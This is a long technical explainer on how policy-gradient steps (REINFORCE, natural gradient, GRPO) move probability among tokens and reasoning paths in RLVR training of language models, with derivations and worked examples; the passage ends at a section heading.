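# How policy-gradient updates move probability among tokens and reasoning paths

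## How one policy-gradient step changes a token distribution

Policy-gradient methods are reinforcement learning algorithms that train a system by sampling actions from its own probabilities, scoring them, and adjusting its parameters so that actions with good scores become more probable and actions with bad scores less so. The methods predate large language models by decades. They reached language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which became widely known with ChatGPT, as Lambert recounts in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers now use them to train models on mathematics and programming.

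A language model's probabilities for the next token add up to one, so training cannot raise one of them without lowering others. The effect of a long training run depends on which tokens gain probability and which lose it at each small step. Researchers disagree about what that effect is. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes one line of work in which training makes a model more reliable at what it could already do but narrows its range, and another in which longer training produces solutions the original model did not reach. Any explanation of either result has to start with how a single step changes the probabilities, which can be derived with calculus.

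### The language model as a policy

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. The prompt plus the tokens the model has added so far make up the prefix. From the prefix the network computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits, z, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities:

π_v = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

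Here π_v is the probability of token v, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Because of that sum, the probabilities depend only on differences between logits. Adding 5 to every logit leaves every probability unchanged, while raising only one token's logit lowers the probability of every other token.

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to the possible actions in each state. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (RRV, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) treats the model as the policy, the prefix as the state, and the next token as the action. A reasoning path is one complete sampled answer, including its working. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given its prefix. A rollout is a reasoning path that the model samples during training.

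Each rollout then gets a reward, which in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) comes from a program that checks the result. Yao and colleagues use the common form, in which the reward is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and every token in the rollout receives that reward. If a rollout takes a pointless detour but still reaches the correct answer, the tokens in the detour therefore also receive a reward of 1.

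Raw rewards are a noisy training signal, so algorithms subtract a reference score called the baseline. The result is the advantage, A, which measures how much better the rollout did than the baseline. Suppose a model solves a problem one time in four, and the baseline is 0.25. A correct rollout has an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and an incorrect one has 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. Algorithms estimate the advantage in different ways. The popular GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), for example, compares each rollout with others for the same prompt. The arithmetic below takes A as given, so it works for any of these algorithms.

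The usual yardstick for the trained model is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. To estimate it, evaluators sample n answers to a problem, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible k-answer selections that contain no correct answer. With 16 samples and 2 correct ones, pass@1 is 0.125 and pass@4 is 1 − 1001/1820 = 0.45. A benchmark score is the average over its problems.

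A model's pass@1 and pass@64 scores can be far apart. RRV and colleagues tested Llama 3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination before any further training. It scored 2.81 per cent at pass@1 and 32.08 per cent at pass@64. The model could produce correct answers to about a third of the problems, but mostly with low probability. Some of those answers may have been lucky, since the checker looks only at the final answer. A training method can raise pass@1 by making good answers more frequent and still lower pass@64 if it suppresses the rare ones, which is why the effect of training on improbable tokens gets so much attention.

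### REINFORCE and the policy gradient theorem

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, gave the basic update. In current notation, after the system samples an action y and receives the reward r, REINFORCE changes the parameters θ by

Δθ = α (r − b) ∇_θ log π_θ(y)

with learning rate α and baseline b. The last factor, the gradient of the log-probability, is the direction in parameter space that makes y more probable fastest. A positive r − b moves the parameters that way, and a negative one moves them the opposite way. The capital letters stand for "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor × Offset Reinforcement × Characteristic Eligibility", which Lambert suspects of being a backronym.

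Williams proved that if every parameter has the same learning rate α, the average of these updates equals α times the gradient of the expected reward, though a single-sample update can point in a quite different direction. He also worked out an episodic version, in which a single reward arrives after several steps and multiplies the sum of the gradients from all of them. RLVR has the same structure, with one reward after hundreds or thousands of tokens.

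The general result is the policy gradient theorem, usually credited to Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (1999), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*. For a model whose expected reward is J, with s_t the prefix before token y_t, it reads

∇_θ J(θ) = E[ Σ_t A_t ∇_θ log π_θ(y_t | s_t) ]

The logarithm comes from the identity ∇p = p ∇log p. We can't compute an average over all possible answers, but the identity lets us write its gradient as an average of gradients, which we can estimate by sampling. The probability of an answer is a product of token probabilities, so its log is a sum, and the gradient for the whole answer splits into one term per token. This lets us study one token at one prefix.

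Subtracting a baseline does not change the expected update, provided the baseline does not depend on the token just sampled. The baseline then only multiplies the gradient of the log-probability by a constant, and that gradient averages to zero over the policy's own samples: Σ_y π_y ∇log π_y = ∇Σ_y π_y = ∇1 = 0. The baseline does change the variance of individual updates. Williams reported a general belief that using an estimate of expected reward as the baseline improves performance, but conceded that his analysis gave no basis for choosing among baselines.

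### The change in the logits

Take a single prefix and treat its logits as the things the algorithm adjusts. The model samples token y, which turns out to have advantage A, and the update has step size η. The log-probability of y is

log π_y = z_y − log Σ_u exp(z_u)

Its derivative with respect to z_y is 1 − π_y. Its derivative with respect to any other logit z_v is −π_v. One gradient step multiplies these by ηA:

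Δz_y = ηA(1 − π_y)

Δz_v = −ηAπ_v, for every v other than y

*Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Li, 2025) points out that the logit changes sum to zero. Their sum is ηA times one minus the total probability, and the probabilities add up to one. The other logits together lose whatever the sampled token's logit gains, each in proportion to its current probability. Williams had earlier given the two-outcome case, where the derivative is the outcome (1 or 0) minus the predicted probability of a 1.

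The factor 1 − π_y makes the logit change smaller for tokens that are already likely. With a positive advantage, a token with probability 0.1 gets a logit increase of 0.9ηA, while a token with probability 0.9 gets only 0.1ηA. Li finds that the length of the logit update vector is η|A|√(1 − 2π_y + S), where S is the sum of the squared probabilities over the vocabulary. S is called the collision probability because it is the chance that two independent draws from the distribution give the same token. It is near 1 when one token has almost all the probability and as low as 1/n when n tokens share it equally. S matters even more for the changes in probability.

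### The change in the probabilities

The algorithm samples from probabilities, and a change in a logit is a different thing from a change in a probability. The softmax derivative links them. Raising z_j by a small amount raises π_j at the rate π_j(1 − π_j), and raising any other logit z_u lowers π_j at the rate π_jπ_u. Adding up the effects of all the logit changes gives, to first order,

Δπ_j = π_j (Δz_j − Σ_u π_u Δz_u)

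*F-GRPO* (2026) gives this standard identity in an appendix. The sum inside the brackets is the average logit change, with each token weighted by its probability. A token gains probability when its logit change is above this average and loses probability when it is below, whether the logit itself rises or falls.

For the policy-gradient step the average has a simple form. The sampled token contributes an extra ηA on top of the −ηAπ_u that every token receives, so the average is ηAπ_y − ηAΣ_uπ_u², or ηA(π_y − S). Putting that and the logit rule into the identity gives the two formulas on which much of the later argument rests:

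Δπ_y = ηAπ_y(1 − 2π_y + S), for the sampled token

Δπ_j = ηAπ_j(S − π_j − π_y), for any other token j

The bracket for the sampled token equals (1 − π_y)² plus the squares of all the other probabilities, so it cannot be negative. A rewarded token always gains and a penalised one always loses, for a small enough step. RRV and colleagues derive this formula, and Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers*, derive both. (Their subject is distillation, where a teacher model's probabilities supply the advantage, but the algebra is indifferent to where A comes from.)

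Whether an unsampled token's probability rises or falls depends on a threshold, S − π_y, which Zhang and colleagues call the watershed. With a positive advantage, unsampled tokens whose probability is below the threshold gain probability along with the sampled token, and those above it lose probability. With a negative advantage, these changes reverse.

The most likely token is always above the threshold, because S is an average of the probabilities weighted by themselves, and an average cannot exceed its largest member. So whenever the model samples a different token, the most likely token's probability falls if the advantage is positive and rises if it is negative. If the model samples the most likely token, the threshold is zero or negative, and every other token moves in the opposite direction from it. In a two-token vocabulary, S − π_j − π_y equals S − 1, which is negative, so the unsampled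 token always moves in the opposite direction from the sampled one. With three or more tokens, an unsampled token can move in the same direction as the sampled one.

The size of the change also depends on the sampled token's probability, π_y. Zhang and colleagues show that the change lies between η|A|π_y(1 − π_y)² and twice that amount, so it is small when π_y is near 0 or 1. RRV and colleagues compare a distribution with one dominant token to one in which several tokens share the probability. A sampled token with probability 0.99 changes by at most about 0.0002η|A|. If two tokens each have probability 0.5, the sampled one changes by 0.25η|A|, more than a thousand times as much.

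These results are accurate to first order, with an error that shrinks as the square of the step size. Zhang and colleagues tested them by applying single updates to random distributions over 100 tokens, and the predicted changes closely matched the actual ones.

### A worked example

Suppose the prefix is "To solve this equation, first" and the model has four candidates for the next token: "factor" with probability 0.60, "expand" with 0.30, "square" with 0.08 and "guess" with 0.02. It samples "expand", the resulting answer is good, and the advantage is +1. The step size is 0.1.

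The sum of squares is S = 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.0064 + 0.0004 = 0.4568, so the threshold is 0.4568 − 0.30 = 0.1568. The token "factor" is above the threshold, and the two rare tokens are below it.

| Token | Probability before | Logit change | First-order probability change | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| factor | 0.60 | −0.060 | −0.0266 | 0.573 |
| expand (sampled) | 0.30 | +0.070 | +0.0257 | 0.326 |
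| square | 0.08 | −0.008 | +0.0006 | 0.0805 |
| guess | 0.02 | −0.002 | +0.0003 | 0.0202 |

The last column comes from putting the new logits through the softmax exactly; the first-order formula lands within 0.001 of it for every token.

"Square" and "guess" both gained probability even though their logits fell, because the softmax denominator shrank by a larger percentage than their numerators. "Factor" had most of the probability and its logit dropped the most, so the denominator, which is the sum of the exponentials, shrank by about 1.4 per cent even after the increase for "expand". The numerator for "square" shrank by only 0.8 per cent and the one for "guess" by 0.2 per cent.

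*F-GRPO* gives a version of the identity for groups of tokens that separates the two effects. The rare pair loses 0.0007 directly, from changes to its own logits, and gains 0.0016 indirectly, through the normalisation, for a net gain of about 0.0009.

Which tokens gain or lose probability depends on which one the model samples. If "factor" had earned the same advantage, the threshold would be negative and the other three tokens would all lose probability, with "square" dropping by about 0.0018. If "guess" had earned it, "guess" would rise from 0.020 to 0.023, a large gain relative to its starting probability. "Expand" would gain more in absolute terms, rising from 0.300 to 0.304, even though the model had not sampled it. All of the added probability would come from "factor."

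So the advantage determines whether the sampled token's probability rises or falls, while the existing distribution determines how the other tokens' probabilities change. As Xia, Hu and colleagues (2026) write in *Distillation as Probability Transport*, "scalar credit is not a transport plan". A penalty also doesn't specify where the freed probability goes. When a less likely token is penalized, most of its lost probability goes to the most likely token, which is called the squeeze effect. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) traces this effect to the larger increase in the most likely token's logit.

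### Where logits mislead

Raising a token's logit raises its probability when the other logits stay fixed, but a policy-gradient step changes all the logits at once, so a token's probability need not move in the same direction as its logit. Yao and colleagues start from the correct logit rule but overlook this when they infer probability changes from it. They write that with a positive advantage the update raises the probability of the sampled token and lowers that of every other token, and that with a negative advantage it raises all the others in proportion to their current probabilities.

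Their reading is correct whenever π_y is at least S. This case is common and includes every update where the model samples its most likely token. The reading is wrong when the model samples a less likely token while another holds most of the probability. In the example above, it wrongly implies that "square" and "guess" lose probability.

The amounts there are under a thousandth each, so the mistake would hardly matter for a claim about the leading tokens, but it can reverse the conclusion about rare ones. Under the actual formula, a rare token loses probability when the most likely token is rewarded and can gain when another, less likely token is rewarded, so whether it declines overall depends on how often each happens. Assuming that every rewarded rollout pushes down all the alternatives it did not use makes that decline look automatic.

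The derivation makes two simplifications that matter when applying it to a real model. First, the step size η measures movement in the logits, whereas the learning rate of a training run (one millionth in RRV and colleagues' work) multiplies changes to the network's weights. The 0.1 in the example therefore does not indicate how far one real step goes. Second, the derivation gives each prefix its own independent set of logits. In a neural network, as Zhang and colleagues point out, the same weights produce the logits at every prefix, so an update for one token also changes probabilities elsewhere. Li describes the logit rule as the change the algorithm seeks to induce. It is safest to read the rule that way, as the intended change from one sampled token before the rest of the batch has affected the same weights.

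## The average update and its dependence on current probability

A training step combines the updates from a batch of rollouts, and some of these updates oppose each other. Rewarding "expand" slightly raised the probability of "square", while rewarding "factor" would have lowered it. The average change in the probability of "square" over many samples depends on how often the model picks each of the other tokens. Since it picks them with the probabilities π, we can calculate this average exactly.

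### The expected change in the logits

Let A(u) be the average advantage of the rollouts that continue with token u at a given prefix. When the model samples v, which happens with probability π_v, the logit of v changes by ηA(v)(1 − π_v). When it samples some other token u, with probability π_u, the logit of v changes by −ηA(u)π_v. Weighting each change by its probability and adding them up gives the expected update that Yao and colleagues state as a theorem:

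E[Δz_v] = ηπ_v [(1 − π_v)A(v) − Σ_{u≠v} π_u A(u)]

The bracket is simpler than it looks. The term −π_vA(v) belongs with the sum, and together they make the average advantage over all tokens, so the bracket is just A(v) minus that average. If we measure advantages from the policy's mean reward at this prefix, the average is zero and the theorem shrinks to

E[Δz_v] = ηπ_v A(v)

*Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) and *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) both derive this short form. On average, a token's logit rises if the token does better than the policy's mean and falls if it does worse.

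The average update to a token's logit depends on how likely the token already is. With the same advantage, a token with probability 0.60 has an average update thirty times as large as one with probability 0.02. The rare token's logit increases more when the model samples it, but the model samples it so seldom that its average update is tiny. Yao and colleagues interpret this factor as creating two stages of training. Rare tokens barely move in the early stage, and good ones can gain probability in the later stage.

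When there are many prefixes, Mei and colleagues show that the gradient at each state also scales with how often the policy visits that state. A good token that follows an unusual opening therefore gains probability slowly, both because the model seldom writes the opening and because it seldom picks the token afterward.

### Why a constant baseline drops out

In the formula, subtracting a constant baseline c lowers A(v) and the average advantage by the same amount, so the expected update does not change.

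This matters in RLVR because the baseline is usually set for the whole prompt, while the update happens at a prefix. Suppose a model solves a problem 25 per cent of the time, but has written a promising opening from which it succeeds 80 per cent of the time. One candidate for the next token leads to success in 70 per cent of cases. Measured against the prompt's baseline of 0.25, that token has an average advantage of +0.45, and sampling it usually raises its logit. But its logit falls on average, because the alternatives do better and push it down when the model samples them. The expected change is ηπ_v(0.70 − 0.80), where η is the learning rate and π_v is the token's current probability. A baseline of 0.80, the success rate from the prefix, would give the same expected change.

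Suppose correct rollouts get a reward of 1 and incorrect ones get 0. With a baseline of 0, incorrect rollouts have zero advantage, so only correct ones change the policy. Raising the baseline to 1 gives correct rollouts zero advantage, and all the change comes from penalising incorrect ones. Both schemes have the same expected update. They can still behave very differently in practice, but the difference must come from something the average leaves out, such as finite samples, large steps, clipping, or a different weighting of prompts.

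Suk and Duan (2025), in *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR*, give a version for complete answers. Let J be the model's success rate on a prompt. They average the gradient of the log-probability separately over correct and incorrect answers, and call the difference between the two averages the gradient gap. With 0/1 rewards the policy gradient is exactly J(1 − J) times this gap. The factor J(1 − J) is 0.25 when the model succeeds half the time and about 0.02 when it succeeds 2 per cent of the time, so problems that the model nearly always fails contribute little to the plain average update, as do those it nearly always solves. (GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which changes this weighting.)

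### A correct token that loses probability

As with a single sample, a token gains probability only if its logit change is above the probability-weighted average. Putting the expected update into that rule gives

E[Δ log π_v] = η[π_v A(v) − Σ_u π_u² A(u)]

The subtracted sum is the same for every token. It is positive when the good tokens' probability is concentrated on a few of them and the bad tokens' probability is spread over many. A good token then loses probability unless its π_vA(v) is at least as large as the sum.

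For example, a prefix might have three possible next tokens. Two, with probabilities 0.60 and 0.02, always lead to a correct answer, and the third, with probability 0.38, always leads to a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.62, so the correct tokens each have an advantage of 0.38 and the wrong one has an advantage of −0.62. The subtracted sum is 0.36 × 0.38 + 0.0004 × 0.38 − 0.1444 × 0.62, or about 0.047.

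| Token | Probability | Advantage | Expected logit change | Expected log-probability change | Expected probability change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, correct | 0.60 | +0.38 | +0.228η | +0.181η | +0.108η |
| Rare, correct | 0.02 | +0.38 | +0.008η | −0.040η | −0.001η |
| Wrong | 0.38 | −0.62 | −0.236η | −0.283η | −0.108η |

The total probability of a correct answer rises by about 0.108η. But the rare correct token loses probability, even though its logit rises and it has the same advantage as the common correct token.

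Splitting the average update by sampled token shows why the rare token loses probability. Rewarding the common correct token contributes −0.00053η to the average change in the rare token's probability. Penalising the wrong token contributes another −0.00049η, because most of the probability it loses goes to the common token. Only sampling the rare token raises its probability, and this contributes just +0.00022η because it happens one time in fifty.

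The outcome depends on the rest of the distribution. If the wrong token has the 0.60 and the common correct one has the 0.38, the rare correct token gains, with a log-probability change of about +0.069η. For 0/1 rewards, let p be the total probability of the correct tokens, C the sum of their squared probabilities and W the same sum for the wrong tokens. A correct token loses probability on average when

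π_v < C − pW/(1 − p)

In the table's example the threshold is about 0.125, so any correct token with a lower probability would decline. If the wrong answers were spread over 38 tokens with probability 0.01 each, the threshold would rise to 0.35. The rare correct token would then decline almost as much as each wrong token (−0.127η compared with −0.141η).

Exact ties like these are a simplification. In a real model, a token's advantage depends on what the model tends to write afterwards, and some tokens lead to success more often than others. But the rare token can lose probability even when it is clearly the better choice. If the common token leads to a correct answer only half the time and the rare one always does, the rare token's log-probability still falls by about 0.005η on the first step.

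One step moves the rare token very little, but the effect accumulates. If the averaged update is applied in very small steps from the table's starting point until the wrong token is down to 1 per cent, the rare correct token falls from 2 per cent to about 0.4 per cent. For two tokens with the same advantage A, each step changes the logarithm of their probability ratio by ηA times the difference in their probabilities. The more probable token therefore increases its lead when both are good (A > 0), but falls faster when both are bad (A < 0), which makes the probabilities of the wrong alternatives more even.

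Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the best token's probability may fall early in training. The table shows that it can fall even under the exact average update, which has no sampling noise.

### Natural gradient and replicator dynamics

The rare token's trouble comes from the factor π_v in the logit update, and other algorithms do without it. The natural policy gradient rescales each step by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly a change in the parameters alters the policy's distribution. For a single table of logits this removes the factor, so the expected change in the logit is ηA(v). With advantages measured from the mean, the average logit change is zero, and

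E[Δ log π_v] = ηA(v)

In the three-token example, the logits of both correct tokens now rise by 0.38η and the logit of the wrong one falls by 0.62η, so the correct tokens keep their original probability ratio of 30 to 1. When the wrong token's probability has fallen to 1 per cent, the rare correct token's has risen to 3.2 per cent, compared with 0.4 per cent under the ordinary gradient.

The same rule describes a population under natural selection. In the replicator dynamics of evolutionary game theory, each strategy's share of the population grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population's average payoff. Hennes and colleagues compared this with the ordinary softmax policy gradient and found that the policy gradient's updates have an extra factor of π. Their algorithm, Neural Replicator Dynamics (NeuRD), skips the gradient through the softmax and adjusts the logits directly. In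 a neural network, this amounts to a natural gradient at the softmax output and an ordinary gradient everywhere else.

Hennes and colleagues' motivating example is a coin-matching game in which the learner scores by matching its opponent's choice. The opponent plays heads for the first 40 per cent of the rounds and tails for the rest, and the learner sees the payoff of both choices every round. By the switch, the policy gradient has pushed tails to a very low probability, so the logit for tails rises slowly even though tails now wins every round. The learner's regret, its shortfall against the best fixed choice, grew roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. With a third option that always loses, the regret grew in direct proportion to the number of rounds. Hedge, an algorithm equivalent to NeuRD in this setting, had near-constant regret in both versions.

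They also trained small neural networks on Kuhn poker, Leduc poker and the card game Goofspiel, reversing the rewards at intervals. NeuRD got closer to equilibrium than the policy gradient in all three games, and did so faster. Unlike the rewards in these games, the standard applied by an answer checker for mathematics stays the same throughout training. But the value of an early token in a solution still changes as the model gets better or worse at completing the solution from there. If the model learned to avoid a token because it could not complete the approach, that token might be worth using later, and the ordinary gradient would be slow to make it likely again.

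When the algorithm can only sample, the natural update has to divide by the token's probability to make up for how rarely an unlikely token appears. Sampling the rare correct token would raise its logit by 0.38η/0.02 = 19η, compared with 0.37η under the ordinary rule. *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Morrill, Bowling and colleagues, 2022) shows that the softmax derivative cancels this division in the ordinary policy gradient, while NeuRD keeps it and therefore has higher variance.

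### Slow escape from a poor start

Most of the theory about where these updates lead concerns bandits, which are problems with a single state where the learner repeatedly picks one of several actions (or "arms", after slot machines) and receives a reward. One prefix with fixed token values is a bandit. Mei and colleagues studied the exact average update, without sampling noise, and proved that it does reach the best action eventually. If the best action is unique, the shortfall in expected reward after t steps is at most

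1/(c²t)

where c is the lowest probability that the best action has at any point in training. They also proved a lower bound that shrinks as 1/t, so apart from the constant no better rate is possible.

The constant can be very large. In one of their simulations, three actions have rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and the worst action starts with 94 per cent of the probability. When the best action started at 5 per cent and the second-best at 1 per cent, the policy was close to optimal after 100 steps. When they swapped those two starting probabilities, the policy took more than 7,000 steps to move away from the second-best action.

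The delay occurs because the expected update to an action's logit is proportional to its probability times its advantage. In the bad start, the second-best action has a smaller advantage than the best action (0.751 against 0.851) but five times the probability, so its logit rises more than four times as fast. It soon has most of the probability, which brings the mean reward close to 0.9. The best action then has an advantage of only about 0.1 and a very small probability, so its logit rises very slowly.

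Convergence can be even slower in problems with many steps. The survey *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) describes constructed cases in which the softmax policy gradient always converges but needs exponential time or longer to reduce the shortfall to a fixed level. It attributes this slowness to the optimal action having a probability near zero. These worst cases are little evidence about a typical mathematics problem, where pretraining has usually given some correct approaches a fair share of the probability.

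When several actions are equally good, the convergence proof by Mei and colleagues tracks the sum of the optimal actions' probabilities. It shows that the policy ends up choosing some optimal action, but not that any particular optimal action keeps its probability. A rare correct token can therefore fade away without contradicting the theorem, as one does in the three-token example.

An entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability, changes this. Mei and colleagues prove that with a bonus of strength τ, the policy converges exponentially fast to probabilities proportional to exp(r/τ), where r is each action's reward. Equally good actions therefore end up equally likely, however rare they were at first. With τ = 0.2, the two correct tokens in the example would each end up at about 0.498. But every wrong token also gets a share, and in a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens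 the same τ would leave the two correct ones with about 0.3 per cent between them. The bonus in language-model training therefore has to be much weaker (Yao and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.0001), and a weaker bonus takes longer to equalize the probabilities of equally good actions.

All these results hold only if the step is small enough. Suk and Duan construct a case in which every update has a positive component along the gradient gap, but the steps are so large that the success rate falls each time until it reaches zero. This happens because the second-order terms can outweigh the first-order gain when incorrect answers vary more than correct ones. They consider this condition plausible for language models, since there are far more ways to answer incorrectly than correctly.

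### What a baseline changes when the algorithm samples

Baselines are usually used to reduce noise, but they can also affect which policy a run ends up with. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) showed that two baselines with the same average update, and even the same variance, can lead to different policies. This happens because a real run follows one sequence of samples, and each update changes what the policy samples next.

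The simplest case Chung and colleagues study is a natural-gradient learner with two arms that give rewards of 1 and 0. With a baseline of −1, both arms have a positive advantage, so whichever one the learner picks becomes more likely. They ran this 100 times for 200 steps at each of three step sizes. The share of runs that settled on the zero-reward arm rose with the step size, from 5 to 14 to 22 per cent. They call this behaviour committal because the policy commits to what it has already been doing. A high baseline has the opposite effect, since it gives most samples a negative advantage and pushes the policy to try something else.

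One experiment separated the baseline's effect on learning from its effect on variance. It used three arms with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and gave the best arm a starting probability of about 0.6 per cent. The baseline that minimises the variance of the updates was shifted up or down by 0.5, which raises the variance equally in either direction. With the lower baseline, some of the 15 runs settled on the second-best arm, while every run with the higher baseline found the best arm. The minimum-variance baseline also did worse than the higher one, because it can fall below 0.7, in which case choosing the second-best arm makes that arm more likely. Using the policy's mean reward as the baseline also led every run to the best arm, though sometimes slowly.

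*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (Mei et al., 2023) proves that if all rewards are positive and there is no baseline, a sampled natural-gradient learner has a positive probability of never finding the best action. A run of suboptimal picks brings their combined probability towards 1 exponentially, which is fast enough that the learner may never sample the best action again. Subtracting the mean reward prevents this. With a suitable step size, the learner then converges to the best action with probability 1, and its shortfall in expected reward shrinks as 1/t. No action's probability decays faster than about 1/t, which is slow enough for the learner to keep trying every action indefinitely.

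*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* attributes the difference to less aggressive updates with the baseline. Lower variance cannot be the explanation, because the variance of the updates is unbounded both with and without the baseline. The proof for noisy rewards, however, relies on a step size that depends on the true average reward of the sampled action, which is unknown during training.

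These proofs concern the natural gradient, which divides by small probabilities, but most language-model training uses the ordinary gradient. The ordinary gradient's variance stays bounded, and Chung and colleagues prove a favourable convergence result for it in the two-armed case. In their simulations, however, low baselines made the ordinary gradient committal too. A language model trained with 0/1 rewards and no baseline would be in a similar position at any prefix where several tokens sometimes lead to success. A mediocre token would gain probability whenever its rollout was correct and lose none when the rollout was incorrect. Subtracting the mean reward gives unsuccessful rollouts a negative advantage, but the algorithm has to estimate that mean, often from only a handful of answers to each prompt.

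## What group-relative advantages change

For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of G rollouts, commonly 8 or 16, and uses the group's average reward as the baseline for scoring each one. Shao, Wang and colleagues introduced the method in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) as a version of PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) that uses fewer computing resources because it omits the second network PPO trains to predict rewards. In their tests, GRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on the MATH benchmark from 46.8 to 51.7 per cent.

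The averaged update derived above assumed a known mean and unlimited samples. GRPO estimates the mean from a finite group of samples, and it also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

### The formula and its values

If rollout i earns reward r_i, its advantage is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Every token in the rollout gets this number. With 0/1 rewards the advantage depends only on the share of the group that is correct, p̂. The standard deviation is √(p̂(1 − p̂)), and a little algebra, which Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SPPO*, also set out, gives

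A = √((1 − p̂)/p̂) for a correct rollout

A = −√(p̂/(1 − p̂)) for an incorrect one

For a group of eight:

| Correct rollouts | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.33 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 | none | none |

The advantages in a group always add up to zero. With one success and seven failures, the success has an advantage of +2.65, and the failures' advantages total −2.65.

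To update the model, GRPO averages over the rollouts and, within each, over its tokens:

(1/G) Σ_i (1/L_i) Σ_t A_i ∇_θ log π_θ(y_{i,t} | s_{i,t})

Here L_i is the number of tokens in rollout i. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) gives the full objective, which also clips large changes in a token's probability, but clipping has no effect on the first step after sampling. The next few derivations omit the factor 1/L_i because it has separate effects.

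### Subtracting the group mean

The group mean is not quite independent of the rollout it is subtracted from, since each rollout's own reward makes up 1/G of it. A leave-one-out baseline, the average of the other G − 1 rewards, is independent and so leaves the average update unchanged. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that the two are nearly the same thing:

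r_i − mean = (1 − 1/G)(r_i − leave-one-out mean)

When one of eight responses succeeds, the leave-one-out advantages are 1 and −1/7, and the mean-centred ones are 0.875 and −0.125, each smaller by an eighth. The average update is therefore (1 − 1/G)∇p, where p is the model's success rate on the prompt and G is the group size. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) derives the same result. The update points in the same direction as the true gradient but is 12.5 per cent shorter at G = 8 and 50 per cent shorter at G = 2.

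A larger learning rate makes up for this. Most GRPO training does not need the correction, because it uses the AdamW optimizer, which divides each step by a running estimate of the gradient's size. Fontana, Simoni and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning* that, with AdamW, multiplying all rewards by a constant has almost no effect unless the objective contains a penalty for drifting from the original model.

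### Dividing by the standard deviation

Let g₊ be the average gradient of the log-probability over the correct rollouts in a group, and g₋ the average over the incorrect ones. With 0/1 rewards, the update from one group is

p̂(1 − p̂)(g₊ − g₋) if the algorithm only subtracts the mean

√(p̂(1 − p̂))(g₊ − g₋) if it also divides by the standard deviation

The difference g₊ − g₋ is a sampled version of Suk and Duan's gradient gap. Bay and Yearick point out that GRPO multiplies this difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, for any group size. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the update contains it squared, so the divided update still depends on it.

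As the group grows, p̂ approaches p and the average update approaches ∇p/√(p(1 − p)). This is the gradient of 2·arcsin√p, whose derivative with respect to p is 1/√(p(1 − p)). Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2026), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, conclude that GRPO without clipping performs gradient ascent on 2·arcsin√p, averaged over prompts, while the plain policy gradient does so on p. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) proves the same result but notes that it describes exact group statistics, not estimates from a finite group.

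The arcsine objective is steepest near 0 and 1. Its slope is about 10 at p = 0.01 and 2 at p = 0.5, so an extra percentage point of success counts about five times as much on the harder prompt. The harder prompt can still get a smaller update. If the gradient gap has the same length for both prompts, the update at p = 0.01 is a fifth the size of the update at p = 0.5. Without division by the standard deviation, it would be a twenty-fifth.

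Both objectives reach their maximum when the model solves every prompt. Until then, they differ in how they trade off success on one prompt against success on another, which matters when the model uses the same weights for all prompts.

Dividing by the standard deviation multiplies every change within a prompt by the same factor, so it does not favour rare tokens. In the earlier three-token example, a common correct token had probability 0.60, a rare correct one 0.02 and a wrong one 0.38. If that choice decides the whole answer, the success rate is 0.62 and the factor is 2.06. The rare correct token's log-probability then falls by 0.082η per step instead of 0.040η.

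With 0/1 rewards, the average update still points along ∇p in finite groups, even though the standard deviation varies with the sample. *Prompts Live on an Arc* shows explicitly that the average over groups with the same number of correct rollouts points along ∇p, whatever that number is. Any weighting that depends only on the number of correct rollouts therefore keeps the average direction.

Other rewards lack this protection. *GradAlign* (2026) gives a counterexample with three equally likely actions and groups of two, where dividing by the standard deviation preserves only which reward was higher. Suppose the rewards are 0, 1 and 10. The action with reward 1 is well below the average of 3.67, so the true gradient lowers its logit nearly as much as that of the action with reward 0. But in groups of two, its reward is the higher one as often as the lower one, so the normalised update leaves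 its logit unchanged on average.

### How much of the reweighting survives in small groups

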